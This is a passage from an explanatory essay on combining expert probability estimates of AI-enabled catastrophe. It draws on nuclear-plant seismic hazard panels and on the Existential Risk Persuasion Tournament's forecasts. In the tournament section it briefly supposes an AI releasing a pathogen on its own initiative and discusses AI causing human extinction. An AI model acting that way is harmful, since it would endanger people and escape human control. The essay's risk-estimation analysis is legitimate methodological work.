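That difference is too small to worry about, but for rare events it can be much larger. Suppose an AI model could cause a catastrophe through either a biological or a cyber attack, and ignore the chance of both. One expert gives the biological attack 1% and the cyber attack 0.01%, while another gives the reverse. They agree that the total risk is 1.01%, so every kind of average gives 1.01% if the analyst asks about the total. If she asks about each attack separately, the logarithmic pool gives 0.10% for each, which adds up to 0.20%. Rescaling doesn't fix this, because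 the third outcome, no catastrophe, already has nearly all the probability. A developer could therefore get under a 1% action level by splitting the question.

The statistician Dennis Lindley argued against requiring a pool to add up in this way in *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* (1983). In the example, the separate answers contain extra information, since each expert gives only a one in 10,000 chance to the attack that worries the other. If those low estimates reflect real knowledge, the total risk should be lower than 1.01%. But the analyst can't tell from the numbers whether they do, and it seems risky to let the estimate depend on how many questions the experts were asked.

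### Updating on new evidence

The main theoretical argument for the logarithmic pool is about how it handles new evidence. Suppose the panel hears a credible report of a plot, and all five experts agree that such a report is ten times as likely in a year with an attack as in a year without one. By Bayes' rule, each expert's odds of an attack then rise tenfold.

The analyst can update the pooled estimate, or she can ask the experts to update theirs and then pool them again. The logarithmic pool gives 3.1% either way, but the linear pool gives 18.9% if she updates the pooled estimate and 13.2% if the experts update first. Statisticians call a pool externally Bayesian if the order of updating and pooling makes no difference. Christian Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984) proved that, under certain technical conditions, only logarithmic pools have this property.

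This is less damaging to the linear pool than it looks, because the mistake was to keep the weights equal after the report appeared. E thought an attack was fairly likely, so E also gave the report a higher probability than the others did. If the analyst believes that exactly one of the five experts is right, the report is evidence for E, and E's weight should rise from 20% to 32%. With the new weights, the linear pool is 18.9% in both cases. Still, an analyst who doesn't want to recalculate the weights after every piece of news has a practical reason to prefer the logarithmic pool.

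Neither pool is a substitute for knowing where the experts' opinions came from. In one of Mennen's examples, two experts start at 50%, find independent evidence against an event, and both end up at 25%. Someone who combined their evidence would conclude that the probability is 10%. If they had both started at 10% and gone up to 25%, the combined evidence would point to 50%. Any average of 25% and 25% is 25%. (Extremizing, which means moving a pooled probability further from the middle, is an attempt to correct for this.)

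### Very low estimates and zeros

A single estimate of zero makes the logarithmic pool zero, however worried the other experts are. Analysts can avoid this by replacing zeros with a small number, but the number they choose affects the result. If A says zero and the analyst replaces it with 0.01%, the pool is 0.32%. With one in a million it is 0.13%, and with one in ten billion it is 0.02%.

People who favour the logarithmic pool see its sensitivity to low estimates as an advantage. An expert who says one in a million instead of one in 10,000 is making a much stronger claim, presumably for a reason, but the difference barely changes the linear pool's result.

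Mennen replies that a more extreme probability doesn't necessarily come from stronger evidence. Suppose someone is about to flip a coin 20 times. One expert gives every possible sequence of heads and tails the same probability, about one in a million. Another gives one particular sequence 10%. The second expert's probability is less extreme, even though that expert claims to know something remarkable about the coin. The logarithmic pool gives the sequence 0.03%, and the linear pool gives it 5%. Similarly, a very low estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe could just mean that the expert has seen no particular reason for concern.

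One of Mennen's readers offered a counterexample in which nine people estimate the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten. The linear pool is about 1%, which is far too high. Another reader pointed out that on some questions the nine might be guessing while the tenth has looked up the answer in a database. The estimates could be identical either way, so no formula that uses only the numbers can distinguish the two cases. We know who is wrong about the lottery because we know how lotteries work, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about expert E.

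### Which average should a decision use?

Many decisions depend on the expected loss, which is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by its cost. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the safeguards cost $10 billion a year, so they are worth buying if the annual risk is above 1%. Suppose also that one of the five experts is right and the analyst has no idea which. There is then a 20% chance that E is right, in which case the expected loss is $100 billion a year. The average over all five experts is $22.8 billion a year, so the safeguards are well worth buying. An analyst who used the logarithmic pool would estimate the loss at $3.2 billion a year and decide not to buy them.

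This is essentially Mennen's case for the linear pool. It assumes that one expert gives well-calibrated probabilities using all the available information, and that the others have nothing to add.

The answer changes if all five experts are making noisy estimates of the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The logarithmic pool, 0.32%, is then a sensible estimate of the true risk. The analyst should still use a somewhat higher number for her decision, because the true risk is uncertain and could be above 0.32% by much more than it could be below it. If the experts' errors are independent and about as large as their disagreement suggests, the expected risk is roughly 0.6%, which is still below the action level.

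The choice of average therefore depends a lot on whether the experts hold rival theories or are making random errors. Righetti found signs of rival theories on one important question, whether any known virus design could cause an epidemic. Among both experts and superforecasters, the answers formed a high cluster and a low cluster, although he suspects that some participants misunderstood the question. There was much less uncertainty about the number of potential attackers. The pooled range covered about one order of magnitude, so an average in the middle seems more reasonable there.

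The same problem comes up after pooling. Righetti's reviewers reached a median of 0.6%, with a 90% range of 0.1% to 3.3%. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is slightly above 1%, because the high values raise it more than the low values reduce it. An analyst who applied the 1% action level to this one distribution would therefore reach a different verdict using the mean than using the median.

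### Accuracy on forecasting platforms

Researchers can test the averages against outcomes by using experts' forecasts of ordinary events. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), Satopää and colleagues pooled forecasts by 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The logarithmic pool was more accurate than both the linear pool and the median.

A later comparison on 847 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus also found the logarithmic pool most accurate. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. With more weight on recent forecasts, the logarithmic pool scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the linear pool 0.122. Without that weighting, they scored 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138, so the weighting improved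 accuracy more than choosing the best average did.

A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* built a simulation that suggests why the logarithmic pool does well. The simulated experts all start at 50% and follow the same stream of news, but each stops at a different random time. Those who have seen the most news tend to have the most extreme probabilities. The logarithmic pool gives extreme probabilities more influence, so it is closer to the best-informed forecasts. Mennen objected that the simulated experts were overconfident, but withdrew the objection after the reader explained the model.

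This reasoning works much less well for rare catastrophes, because few people start at 50% when they think about the chance of a catastrophe this year. An expert who did would need a lot of evidence to reach 0.01%. But if everyone starts at around 0.01%, the expert who says 10% has moved the furthest and may have seen the most evidence.

The Metaculus comparison also contained no estimates as low as those of A, B and C on the illustrative panel, because forecasts could only range from 1% to 99%. The averages hardly differ in the middle of the scale. For forecasts of 20%, 40% and 60%, the linear pool is 40% and the logarithmic pool is 38.6%, whereas on the illustrative panel they differ by a factor of seven.

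It would take many outcomes to show which average is better for rare events, as with the outbreak forecasts for 2028. If the pools gave 0.32% and 2.28% on a series of independent questions, about 116 in a row would have to pass without an event before the results favoured the lower figure by ten to one. The platform results are therefore a good reason to use the logarithmic pool for elections and wars, but only a weak reason to trust 0.32% over 2.28% for a catastrophe that has never happened.

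### Averaging ranges

If the experts give ranges instead of single probabilities, the analyst can average the ranges or mix the distributions behind them. Quantile averaging averages the experts' 5th percentiles, then their 50th, then their 95th. Mixing takes a linear pool of their whole distributions.

Suppose one expert's 90% range for the yearly risk is 0.001% to 0.01% and another's is 1% to 10%. Taking the geometric average of the two lower ends and of the two upper ends gives a range of about 0.03% to 0.3%. This range matches neither expert's view, since it is entirely above the first expert's range and entirely below the second's.

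If each expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, each gives only about a one in 2,000 chance that the risk is between 0.03% and 0.3%, yet the analyst would be presenting that as a 90% range. Taking the arithmetic average of each end gives 0.5% to 5%, which overlaps with the higher expert's range but barely reflects the lower expert's.

The mixture has a 90% range of about 0.0013% to 7.8%. This range is too wide to be much use as a summary, but the mixture accurately describes what the two experts believe, and a graph would show two separate peaks. Its mean is 2.0%, while the mean of the geometrically averaged distribution is 0.13%. With an action level of 1%, the choice between averaging and mixing would again determine whether to act.

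When the ranges mostly overlap, the two methods give similar results. For ranges of 0.1% to 1% and 0.2% to 2%, the geometric average is 0.14% to 1.4% and the mixture is about 0.12% to 1.6%. Quantile averaging is then a reasonable shortcut, and using medians instead of means protects it against a misplaced decimal point.

Medians behave differently when a larger panel splits into two camps. Suppose five of 11 reviewers give a range of 0.001% to 0.01% and the other six give 1% to 10%. The median is the sixth-lowest answer, so the pooled range is 1% to 10%, the same as the majority's. If one of the six switches sides, the pooled range becomes 0.001% to 0.01%, a thousand times lower. Righetti's reviewers weren't split this cleanly, but some of their ranges didn't overlap either, which only his charts of the individual answers show.

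## Earthquake risk at nuclear plants and the expert who dominated the average

A single high estimate can outweigh every other answer in a linear pool. American nuclear regulators ran into this problem in the 1980s, when two groups used expert panels to estimate earthquake hazard at largely the same plants and got very different averages. A committee later studied what went wrong and wrote guidance on running such panels, including how to handle an expert who disagrees sharply with the others.

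### Two studies of the same plants

Seismic hazard is the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength, such as 0.2g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. It does not measure how much shaking a plant can survive. Large earthquakes are rare east of the Rocky Mountains, so analysts need experts to judge where earthquakes could start, how often they happen, and how strongly they would shake the ground at a given distance.

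Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied 69 plant sites for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994) reports that 11 experts judged where and how often earthquakes would happen, and five others judged how strong the shaking would be. Livermore calculated the hazard for all 55 pairings of an earthquake expert with a shaking expert, then combined the results. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the power industry funds, studied 56 of the same sites. It put its earthquake experts into six teams, and its own analysts chose and weighted the models of shaking.

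The NRC, the Department of Energy (DOE) and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee in 1993, largely because nobody could fully explain why the two studies' results differed. The committee's report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), says that the studies' mean hazards differed significantly at most eastern sites, but their medians were much closer.

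### How one expert came to dominate

Each of Livermore's five ground-motion experts supplied models that predicted shaking from an earthquake's magnitude and distance. The fifth expert's model produced much higher hazard estimates than the others.

A modest difference in predicted shaking can greatly change the estimated chance of dangerous shaking. For example, one expert might expect a certain earthquake to shake a plant at 0.05g, while another expects 0.1g. Both expect about two-thirds of actual readings to fall within a factor of 1.8 of their prediction. The first expert then gives a 1% chance that the shaking will exceed 0.2g, and the second gives 12%.

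The fifth expert had combined two sets of data. Eastern records showed how an earthquake's intensity, a measure of what people feel and what breaks, fades with distance. Californian records showed how much the ground accelerates at each intensity. Critics objected that Californian earthquakes differ from eastern ones in the frequency and duration of their shaking, so the same intensity could correspond to a different acceleration in the east. According to *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991*, part of a DOE standard, Livermore had recognised by 1987 that this expert could dominate its highest hazard estimates, especially at plants built on rock.

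DOE's *Summary of LLNL/EPRI Ratio for Peak Ground Acceleration* (1992) shows what happened when analysts left the expert out. The table gives the ratio of Livermore's hazard to EPRI's at 0.2g for the middle site in each group.

| Sites | With the fifth expert | Without the fifth expert |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear sites | 1.67 | 1.06 |
| Rock sites | 1.75 | 1.02 |
| Soil sites | 1.68 | 1.24 |

These ratios compare the two studies' median hazards, so even the median depended noticeably on one expert. If the five experts counted equally and the fifth's results were always the highest, removing those results would move the median down to what had been the 40th percentile. The mean is even more sensitive to a single outlier. Budnitz and colleagues write that in some studies equal weighting had let one outlier outweigh all the other experts, giving an answer that not even the outlier thought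 was representative of the field.

Removing the expert brought Livermore's results closer to EPRI's, but that doesn't prove the new results were more accurate. The DOE working group suspected that EPRI had understated its uncertainty about how shaking fades with distance, and it recommended against using the mean from either study.

### What better questions changed

Livermore questioned its experts again in 1992 and 1993. In the 1980s, the earthquake experts had filled in questionnaires about the two numbers, a and b, in a standard formula for how many earthquakes of each magnitude to expect:

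log N = a − b × magnitude

where N is the number of earthquakes and the logarithm is to base 10. They also had to say how uncertain they were about each number, which is harder than it sounds. If a stays the same, an error of 0.1 in b changes the expected number of magnitude 7 earthquakes by a factor of five. But a and b aren't independent. If records show how many magnitude 4 earthquakes occur, a higher b has to come with a higher a, and the same error changes the number of magnitude 7 earthquakes by only a factor of two.

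In the new interviews, Livermore asked the experts directly how many earthquakes to expect at one small and one large magnitude. It also gave them graphs of past earthquakes and of what their earlier answers implied, and checked their new answers against the historical data. Sobel reports that the experts' preferred values changed little but every expert's uncertainty shrank significantly.

The ground-motion experts met to hear the latest research before their interviews. Livermore then asked them how much shaking to expect in specific cases, such as 10 km from a magnitude 5 earthquake.

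The mean hazard at 0.2g fell by a factor of 5 to 30, depending on the site. The new earthquake answers alone reduced it by a factor of about 5, and the new ground-motion answers by a factor of 1 to 10. The fifth expert was therefore only part of the problem. Many of the other experts had also pushed up the mean by giving very wide uncertainties.

The mean can fall a long way even if no expert changes their middle estimate. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 15% chance that the true rate of large earthquakes is more than ten times her middle estimate. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, her mean is about 12 times her middle estimate. If she replaces "ten times" with "three times", her mean falls by a factor of nearly seven, to 1.8 times her middle estimate.

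An AI panel could make the same mistake if it asked experts for abstract parameters. It would be safer to ask how many of 100 novices would complete a given step of an attack, and then show the experts what their answers imply for the whole attack.

### Evaluators and integrators

The committee concluded that the main pitfalls in these studies were matters of procedure, not earth science. One was that experts often defended their own theories when the analyst needed them to assess everyone's. It therefore separated four roles:

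- A proponent argues for a particular theory or model.
- A resource expert knows a particular dataset or method, such as the faults near a site.
- An evaluator considers all the competing theories and judges how credible each one is.
- An integrator takes responsibility for a final distribution that represents the views of the informed technical community.

The same person can have different roles, as long as everyone knows which role applies at the time. "Informed" means the integrator must estimate what specialists would think if they had all seen the same data and taken part in the same discussions.

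The committee also described four levels of study:

| Level | How the integrator learns what specialists think |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the literature and draws on experience |
| 2 | Also contacts specialists and proponents |
| 3 | Also brings them together to debate |
| 4 | Runs a formal panel of evaluators and combines their judgments |

The higher levels suit questions that are complex, contentious and important to the result. A study can use different levels for different questions. In the committee's example, engineers assessing a bridge in Illinois hold a workshop on the disputed history of large earthquakes nearby, but rely on published work for everything else. In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, a full panel might similarly be worthwhile for the disputed question of whether any known virus design could cause an epidemic, but not for the number of potential attackers.

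At Level 4, each expert hears the case for each model, then gives the integrator her own estimate and uncertainty. The integrator next asks her to estimate what the whole informed community would say. The experts don't have to agree on the science, but the integrator hopes they will agree on a fair picture of the community's views.

That kind of agreement seems much easier to reach. In the committee's workshops, the experts disagreed about which model of shaking they would choose if they could use only one, but they gave the models very similar weights when they could divide their confidence among them.

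### When to discount an outlier

The committee wanted integrators to end up with equal weights if possible, because it is hard to defend a claim that one expert is better than another. But it thought equal weights were justified only if the experts were equally credible and the panel was a fair sample of the wider community. The experts also had to rely on separate data and models, which is almost impossible, or depend on shared ones to the same degree.

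The last condition gives the integrator a reason to discount an outlier without calling that expert a worse scientist. One expert in an earlier study was certain that earthquakes of the highest possible intensity could strike throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, that view would get a fifth of the weight. The committee argues that if only one specialist in a hundred holds it, the weight should be closer to 1%.

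If expert E's weight in the illustrative panel fell from 20% to 1% and the other four experts shared the rest equally, the linear pool would drop from 2.28% to 0.45%, and the developer could go ahead without stronger safeguards. The pool crosses the 1% action level when E's weight is about 7%, so the developer's obligations would depend on whether more than about one specialist in 15 agrees with E.

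Under the committee's definition, an expert is an outlier only if their estimate is far from the others and, in the view of the integrator and the rest of the panel, they can't support it with solid data or reasoning. Livermore's fifth expert arguably met both conditions, since critics had identified a specific weakness in the expert's model that would have been a problem whatever answer it gave. By the early 1990s, the expert had changed the model.

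This test works poorly for the illustrative panel because neither E, who estimates 10%, nor A, who estimates 0.01%, has a record of AI-enabled catastrophes to support the estimate. An integrator who demanded solid data only from E would be treating the low estimate as the default without arguing for it.

The committee's advice makes this more likely. The committee tells integrators not to bother discounting an expert who barely affects the result, which it says is usually the case for low estimates. This saves time and avoids arguments, but if integrators only discount high estimates, discounting can only lower the pooled risk. Cutting A's weight to 1% would raise the pool from 2.28% to 2.82%, a smaller change than discounting E makes but not a trivial one. It would be fairer to examine the reasoning behind both extremes before calculating how much either matters.

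A study of Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, set rules in advance for removing experts from the panel altogether. The rules allowed removal of experts who championed one theory and excluded all others, failed to do the work or disrupted the meetings, but not of experts who merely gave unusual answers.

### The rational impartial observer

The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF), in which the experts make the final judgment instead of an integrator. Each expert reviews a shared summary of the evidence and privately writes down a range and a middle estimate. A facilitator then shows everyone's answers and leads a discussion of the differences.

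Finally, the group agrees on one distribution to represent what a rational impartial observer would believe after listening to the whole discussion. The experts don't have to adopt it as their own opinion. On the illustrative panel, A and E could both keep their own estimates and still agree that such an observer would give each estimate some weight. Methods such as Delphi and IDEA also let experts revise their answers after feedback, but don't require them to settle on a single distribution.

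The observer's beliefs needn't match the balance of opinion in the field. If most specialists rely on a study that turns out to contain an error, an impartial observer should immediately stop trusting it. The committee's method should in principle do the same, because the integrator is supposed to estimate what specialists would think if they were fully informed. But an integrator may find it easier to count the views specialists already hold than to work out what they would think after a discussion they didn't attend.

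SHELF does not need a powerful integrator, but it depends more on the group. A forceful member might persuade the others that a rational observer would share her view, or the group might settle on a compromise because it is late in the day. Budnitz and colleagues similarly worried that ordinary consensus can reflect negotiation and strong personalities more than the evidence.

### Objections to the integrator

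Critics can object that the integrator's judgment replaces the experts'. The committee says that the integrator is not a "super-expert", but one of its own examples suggests otherwise, because the integrator takes a position on the science, though a modest one. In the example, two experts give different distributions because they disagree about whether a piece of evidence is relevant. The integrator studies their arguments, decides that the evidence matters for some values but probably not for very low ones, and draws a curve that neither expert proposed.

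The committee replies that the integrator must publish the experts' own distributions and arguments alongside the combined curve, and let the experts respond to it. Outside specialists should also review the study while they can still correct its course. The committee admits that reviewers this closely involved may lose some objectivity. This would be a bigger concern if an AI developer chose both the integrator and the reviewers for a study of its own model, so it would be sensible to add a second set of reviewers who see only the finished work.

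The objection that an outlier might be right is harder to answer. A distribution of informed opinion shows what specialists believe, and they can all be wrong together. Expert estimates of earthquake hazard did later rise. NRC's *Issue 199* concerns the yearly probability that shaking would exceed the level 29 eastern plants were designed for. Regulators had put the typical figure at 1 in 100,000, but preliminary work in 2004 suggested 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because of new models of ground shaking. Between 2008 and 2011, a Level 3 study built a new model of eastern earthquakes. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* reports that this model was likely to give higher hazard estimates than earlier ones.

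These increases show that two panels' estimates can move closer together without reaching a stable answer. They don't show that the fifth expert was right, since a flawed model can err in the right direction.

An integrator can reduce the danger by publishing the full spread of opinion. For the illustrative panel, she could report the linear pool with and without E, along with E's reasons. A regulator would then know that the decision depends on one person's argument and could examine that argument. But the spread alone isn't enough to decide how much weight the argument should get.

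### Where the comparison with AI fails

The seismologists had evidence that panels on AI danger lack. Livermore could show its experts about 300 years of historical earthquake records and several decades of instrument readings. Small earthquakes are common, and the formula that links them to large ones gives experts a starting point for estimating events they have never seen. Nobody has found a similar formula that links minor AI-assisted crimes to catastrophic ones.

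Seismologists can also test their forecasts. Mak and Schorlemmer, in *A Comparison between the Forecast by the United States National Seismic Hazard Maps*, checked four editions of the official hazard maps against observed shaking. They had to combine observations from whole regions to have enough data for a meaningful test, and there are no such observations for AI-enabled catastrophes.

Earthquake hazard is also more stable than AI danger. The committee hoped a good study would last five to ten years unless important new evidence appeared, which is reasonable when the faults hardly change in that time. But attackers can learn from failure and switch to better tools, and a new AI model could make an estimate obsolete within months.

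Finally, the informed community is much harder to define for AI-assisted attacks than for earthquake hazard. Earthquake studies can recruit from established fields such as seismology and geology. For AI-assisted attacks, the community might include virologists, security researchers, AI developers and forecasters, and these groups may disagree about the risk. If 3% of one group and 15% of another agree with expert E, the integrator's choice of group determines whether the illustrative panel's estimate is above or below the 1% action level.

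## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the limits of discussion

The choice of average matters because experts can still disagree after long discussion. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave experts and superforecasters four months to persuade each other about threats to humanity, with prizes for good arguments. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

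### Delphi and IDEA

Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, usually has experts answer a questionnaire privately, without meeting. The organisers send back everyone's answers and reasons without names, so a famous professor has no extra influence. The experts can then revise their answers, and the cycle repeats for a few rounds.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed experts in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In later rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's earlier answers along with other people's written reasons.

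IDEA lets the experts talk to each other. The name stands for its four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate.
2. Discuss: the group compares the estimates and talks about why they differ.
3. Estimate: each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. Aggregate: the analyst combines the second estimates.

Each estimate also has four parts: the expert's best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the truth lies between those two values. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence by letting her admit, for example, that she is only 60% sure of her range.

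Analysts usually convert experts' ranges to the same confidence level before combining them. Suppose an expert's best guess is 10% and she is 60% confident in a range of 4% to 24%. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 1% to 31%. For small risks, this can put the lower end below zero, as it does when the best guess is 1% and the 60% range is 0.1% to 10%. The analyst can instead stretch the range on a logarithmic scale, which gives about 0.03% to 32%.

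*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* applies IDEA to cyber attacks. Experts assume that a given benchmark task is the hardest one a certain model can solve more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group with full access to that model would develop a certain type of malware. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, so their answers show how the risk rises with the model's ability.

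After the second round, the analysts fit a distribution to each expert's answers and draw random samples from all the distributions. If they draw equally from each one, the result is an equally weighted linear pool. IDEA therefore still requires someone to choose a formula for combining the answers. The 2025 Delphi survey averaged its experts' probabilities, while the 2022 tournament reported medians.

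### Discussion can change which average matters

Suppose the illustrative panel meets and hears no new evidence, but every expert moves halfway towards the middle of the group. The result depends on what they think the middle is.

| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the meeting | 2.28% | 0.32% | 0.30% |
| Everyone moves halfway to the logarithmic pool | 0.59% | 0.32% | 0.31% |
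| Everyone moves halfway to the linear pool | 2.28% | 1.79% | 1.29% |

If the experts think in orders of magnitude, they move towards 0.32%, and the linear pool falls below the 1% action level. ("Halfway" in this row means halfway in log-odds.) If they think in percentage points, they move towards 2.28%, and the other two averages rise above the action level.

All three averages give the same result after either meeting, but the experts have in effect chosen an average already, probably without noticing. A facilitator who shows them the panel's mean or median may be making that choice for them.

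The meeting also makes the panel look better informed than it is. In the table's middle row, A and E end up a factor of 33 apart instead of 1,000, although nobody has learned anything about the risk.

### Four months of argument

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. According to Bridget Williams, participants first made their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons. They later joined teams, and each team wrote a shared page with the best argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower forecasts, and the main points of disagreement. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout the tournament's four stages.

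The organisers rewarded accuracy as well as persuasive writing. For questions about the years after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

Rose Hadshar gives the medians after all this discussion:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
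| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views despite months of argument.

Much of the argument about AI was over whether it could physically kill everyone, a question neither side could settle by looking something up. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Others replied that there are many possible methods, including biological and nuclear weapons, and that an AI might need to succeed only once.

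The organisers worried that discussing biological extinction might produce dangerous ideas, so they asked about it only in private surveys before and after the tournament. In the second survey, the experts' estimate of the risk by 2100 was 1.01%, 84 times the superforecasters' estimate of 0.012%.

The gap on AI was only a factor of eight, but that does not show that discussion helped. Just seven biology experts answered the second survey, and AI and biology could easily have started with different gaps.

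The groups gave fairly similar forecasts on specific routes to a biological disaster, such as laboratory leaks and bioweapons use. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for these routes. The experts may also have been thinking of routes that the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on its own initiative. A discussion might have revealed which explanation was correct.

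Fourteen biology experts answered the first survey, but half of them had left by the second. Dropouts can change a median even if nobody changes their mind. Among the participants who answered the closing survey, the median tournament forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI experts. For the full groups, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. Comparisons of a panel before and after discussion should therefore include the same people both times.

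The groups disagreed about the probabilities, but when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce existential risks, both gave AI the largest share.

### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The difference between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

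The experts did better on AI. Here is the probability each group had given to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

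If these were four independent events, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to one. But all four depend on how fast AI improves, and if they amount to only one independent observation, they favour the experts by between two and four to one.

Superforecasters came closer than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts.

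In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their success on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency among experts to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be correct for AI in those years.

None of this shows whose long-run estimates to trust. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A real relationship could still exist, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly.

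The questions were also a poor test of whether forecasters could foresee a catastrophe. An AI catastrophe would break sharply from the current trend, but many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This is partly why individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, which is more than five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups. On these questions, combining forecasts was much more useful than deciding which group to believe.

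More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one if he doesn't.

### Why neither side moved

The participants may not have argued hard enough. Some said that they were tired by the time experts and superforecasters exchanged views, and that nothing required them to post. Others found written comments a poor way to explore complicated disagreements.

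Better engagement doesn't seem to be enough to produce agreement. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, describes a follow-up project, a form of adversarial collaboration, with 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it and came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. Karger acknowledges that critics could still say the participants didn't engage properly, but he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have led them to agree.

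He finds more support for the idea that people start with different views of the world, such as how fragile society is or how well regulators respond to danger. In the tournament, participants who gave a high estimate for one risk tended to give high estimates for others, which would be unlikely if they disagreed only about AI.

People who start from different views can keep disagreeing even if they interpret new evidence the same way. Suppose an AI expert puts the risk of extinction at 3% and a superforecaster puts it at 0.38%. They then see a result that both consider five times as likely in a world where AI will cause extinction as in one where it won't. By Bayes' rule, the expert's estimate rises to 13.4% and the superforecaster's to 1.9%. Their odds still differ by a factor of eight, and the gap in percentage points has grown from 2.6 to 11.5.

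Differences over timing also explain part of the gap. In the closing survey, participants supposed that AGI had arrived by 2070 and estimated the chance of human extinction. For extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 1% and the AI experts' was 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. The groups were much closer over the longer period, so some of the superforecasters may have expected the danger to arrive later, not to disappear. (The survey asked about extinction in general, not specifically extinction caused by AI.)

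Each group also had grounds to distrust the other's expertise. Superforecasters could point out that the organisers had recruited some experts through organisations that work on existential risk, which probably attract people who are already worried. Experts could reply that superforecasters earned their records mostly on short-run questions about politics and economics. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the near-term questions, so those results give neither group a good reason to defer to the other.

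Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, that participants looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. They also expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were.

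This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Someone who thinks AI is harmless today but will be very dangerous in 2080 would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for the end of the century.

### When agreement is a good sign

Discussion makes people more accurate on some questions. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Navajas and colleagues asked more than 5,000 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The participants answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's original answers.

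Lorenz and colleagues got a worse result in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). Their participants saw other people's estimates but didn't discuss them. When participants revised their own estimates, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group was no more accurate.

One likely reason for the difference is that debaters can exchange facts and methods. Someone can estimate the Eiffel Tower's height by comparing it with a building she knows, and the others can see that this makes sense. It is much harder to recognise a good method for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, so debate may help less.

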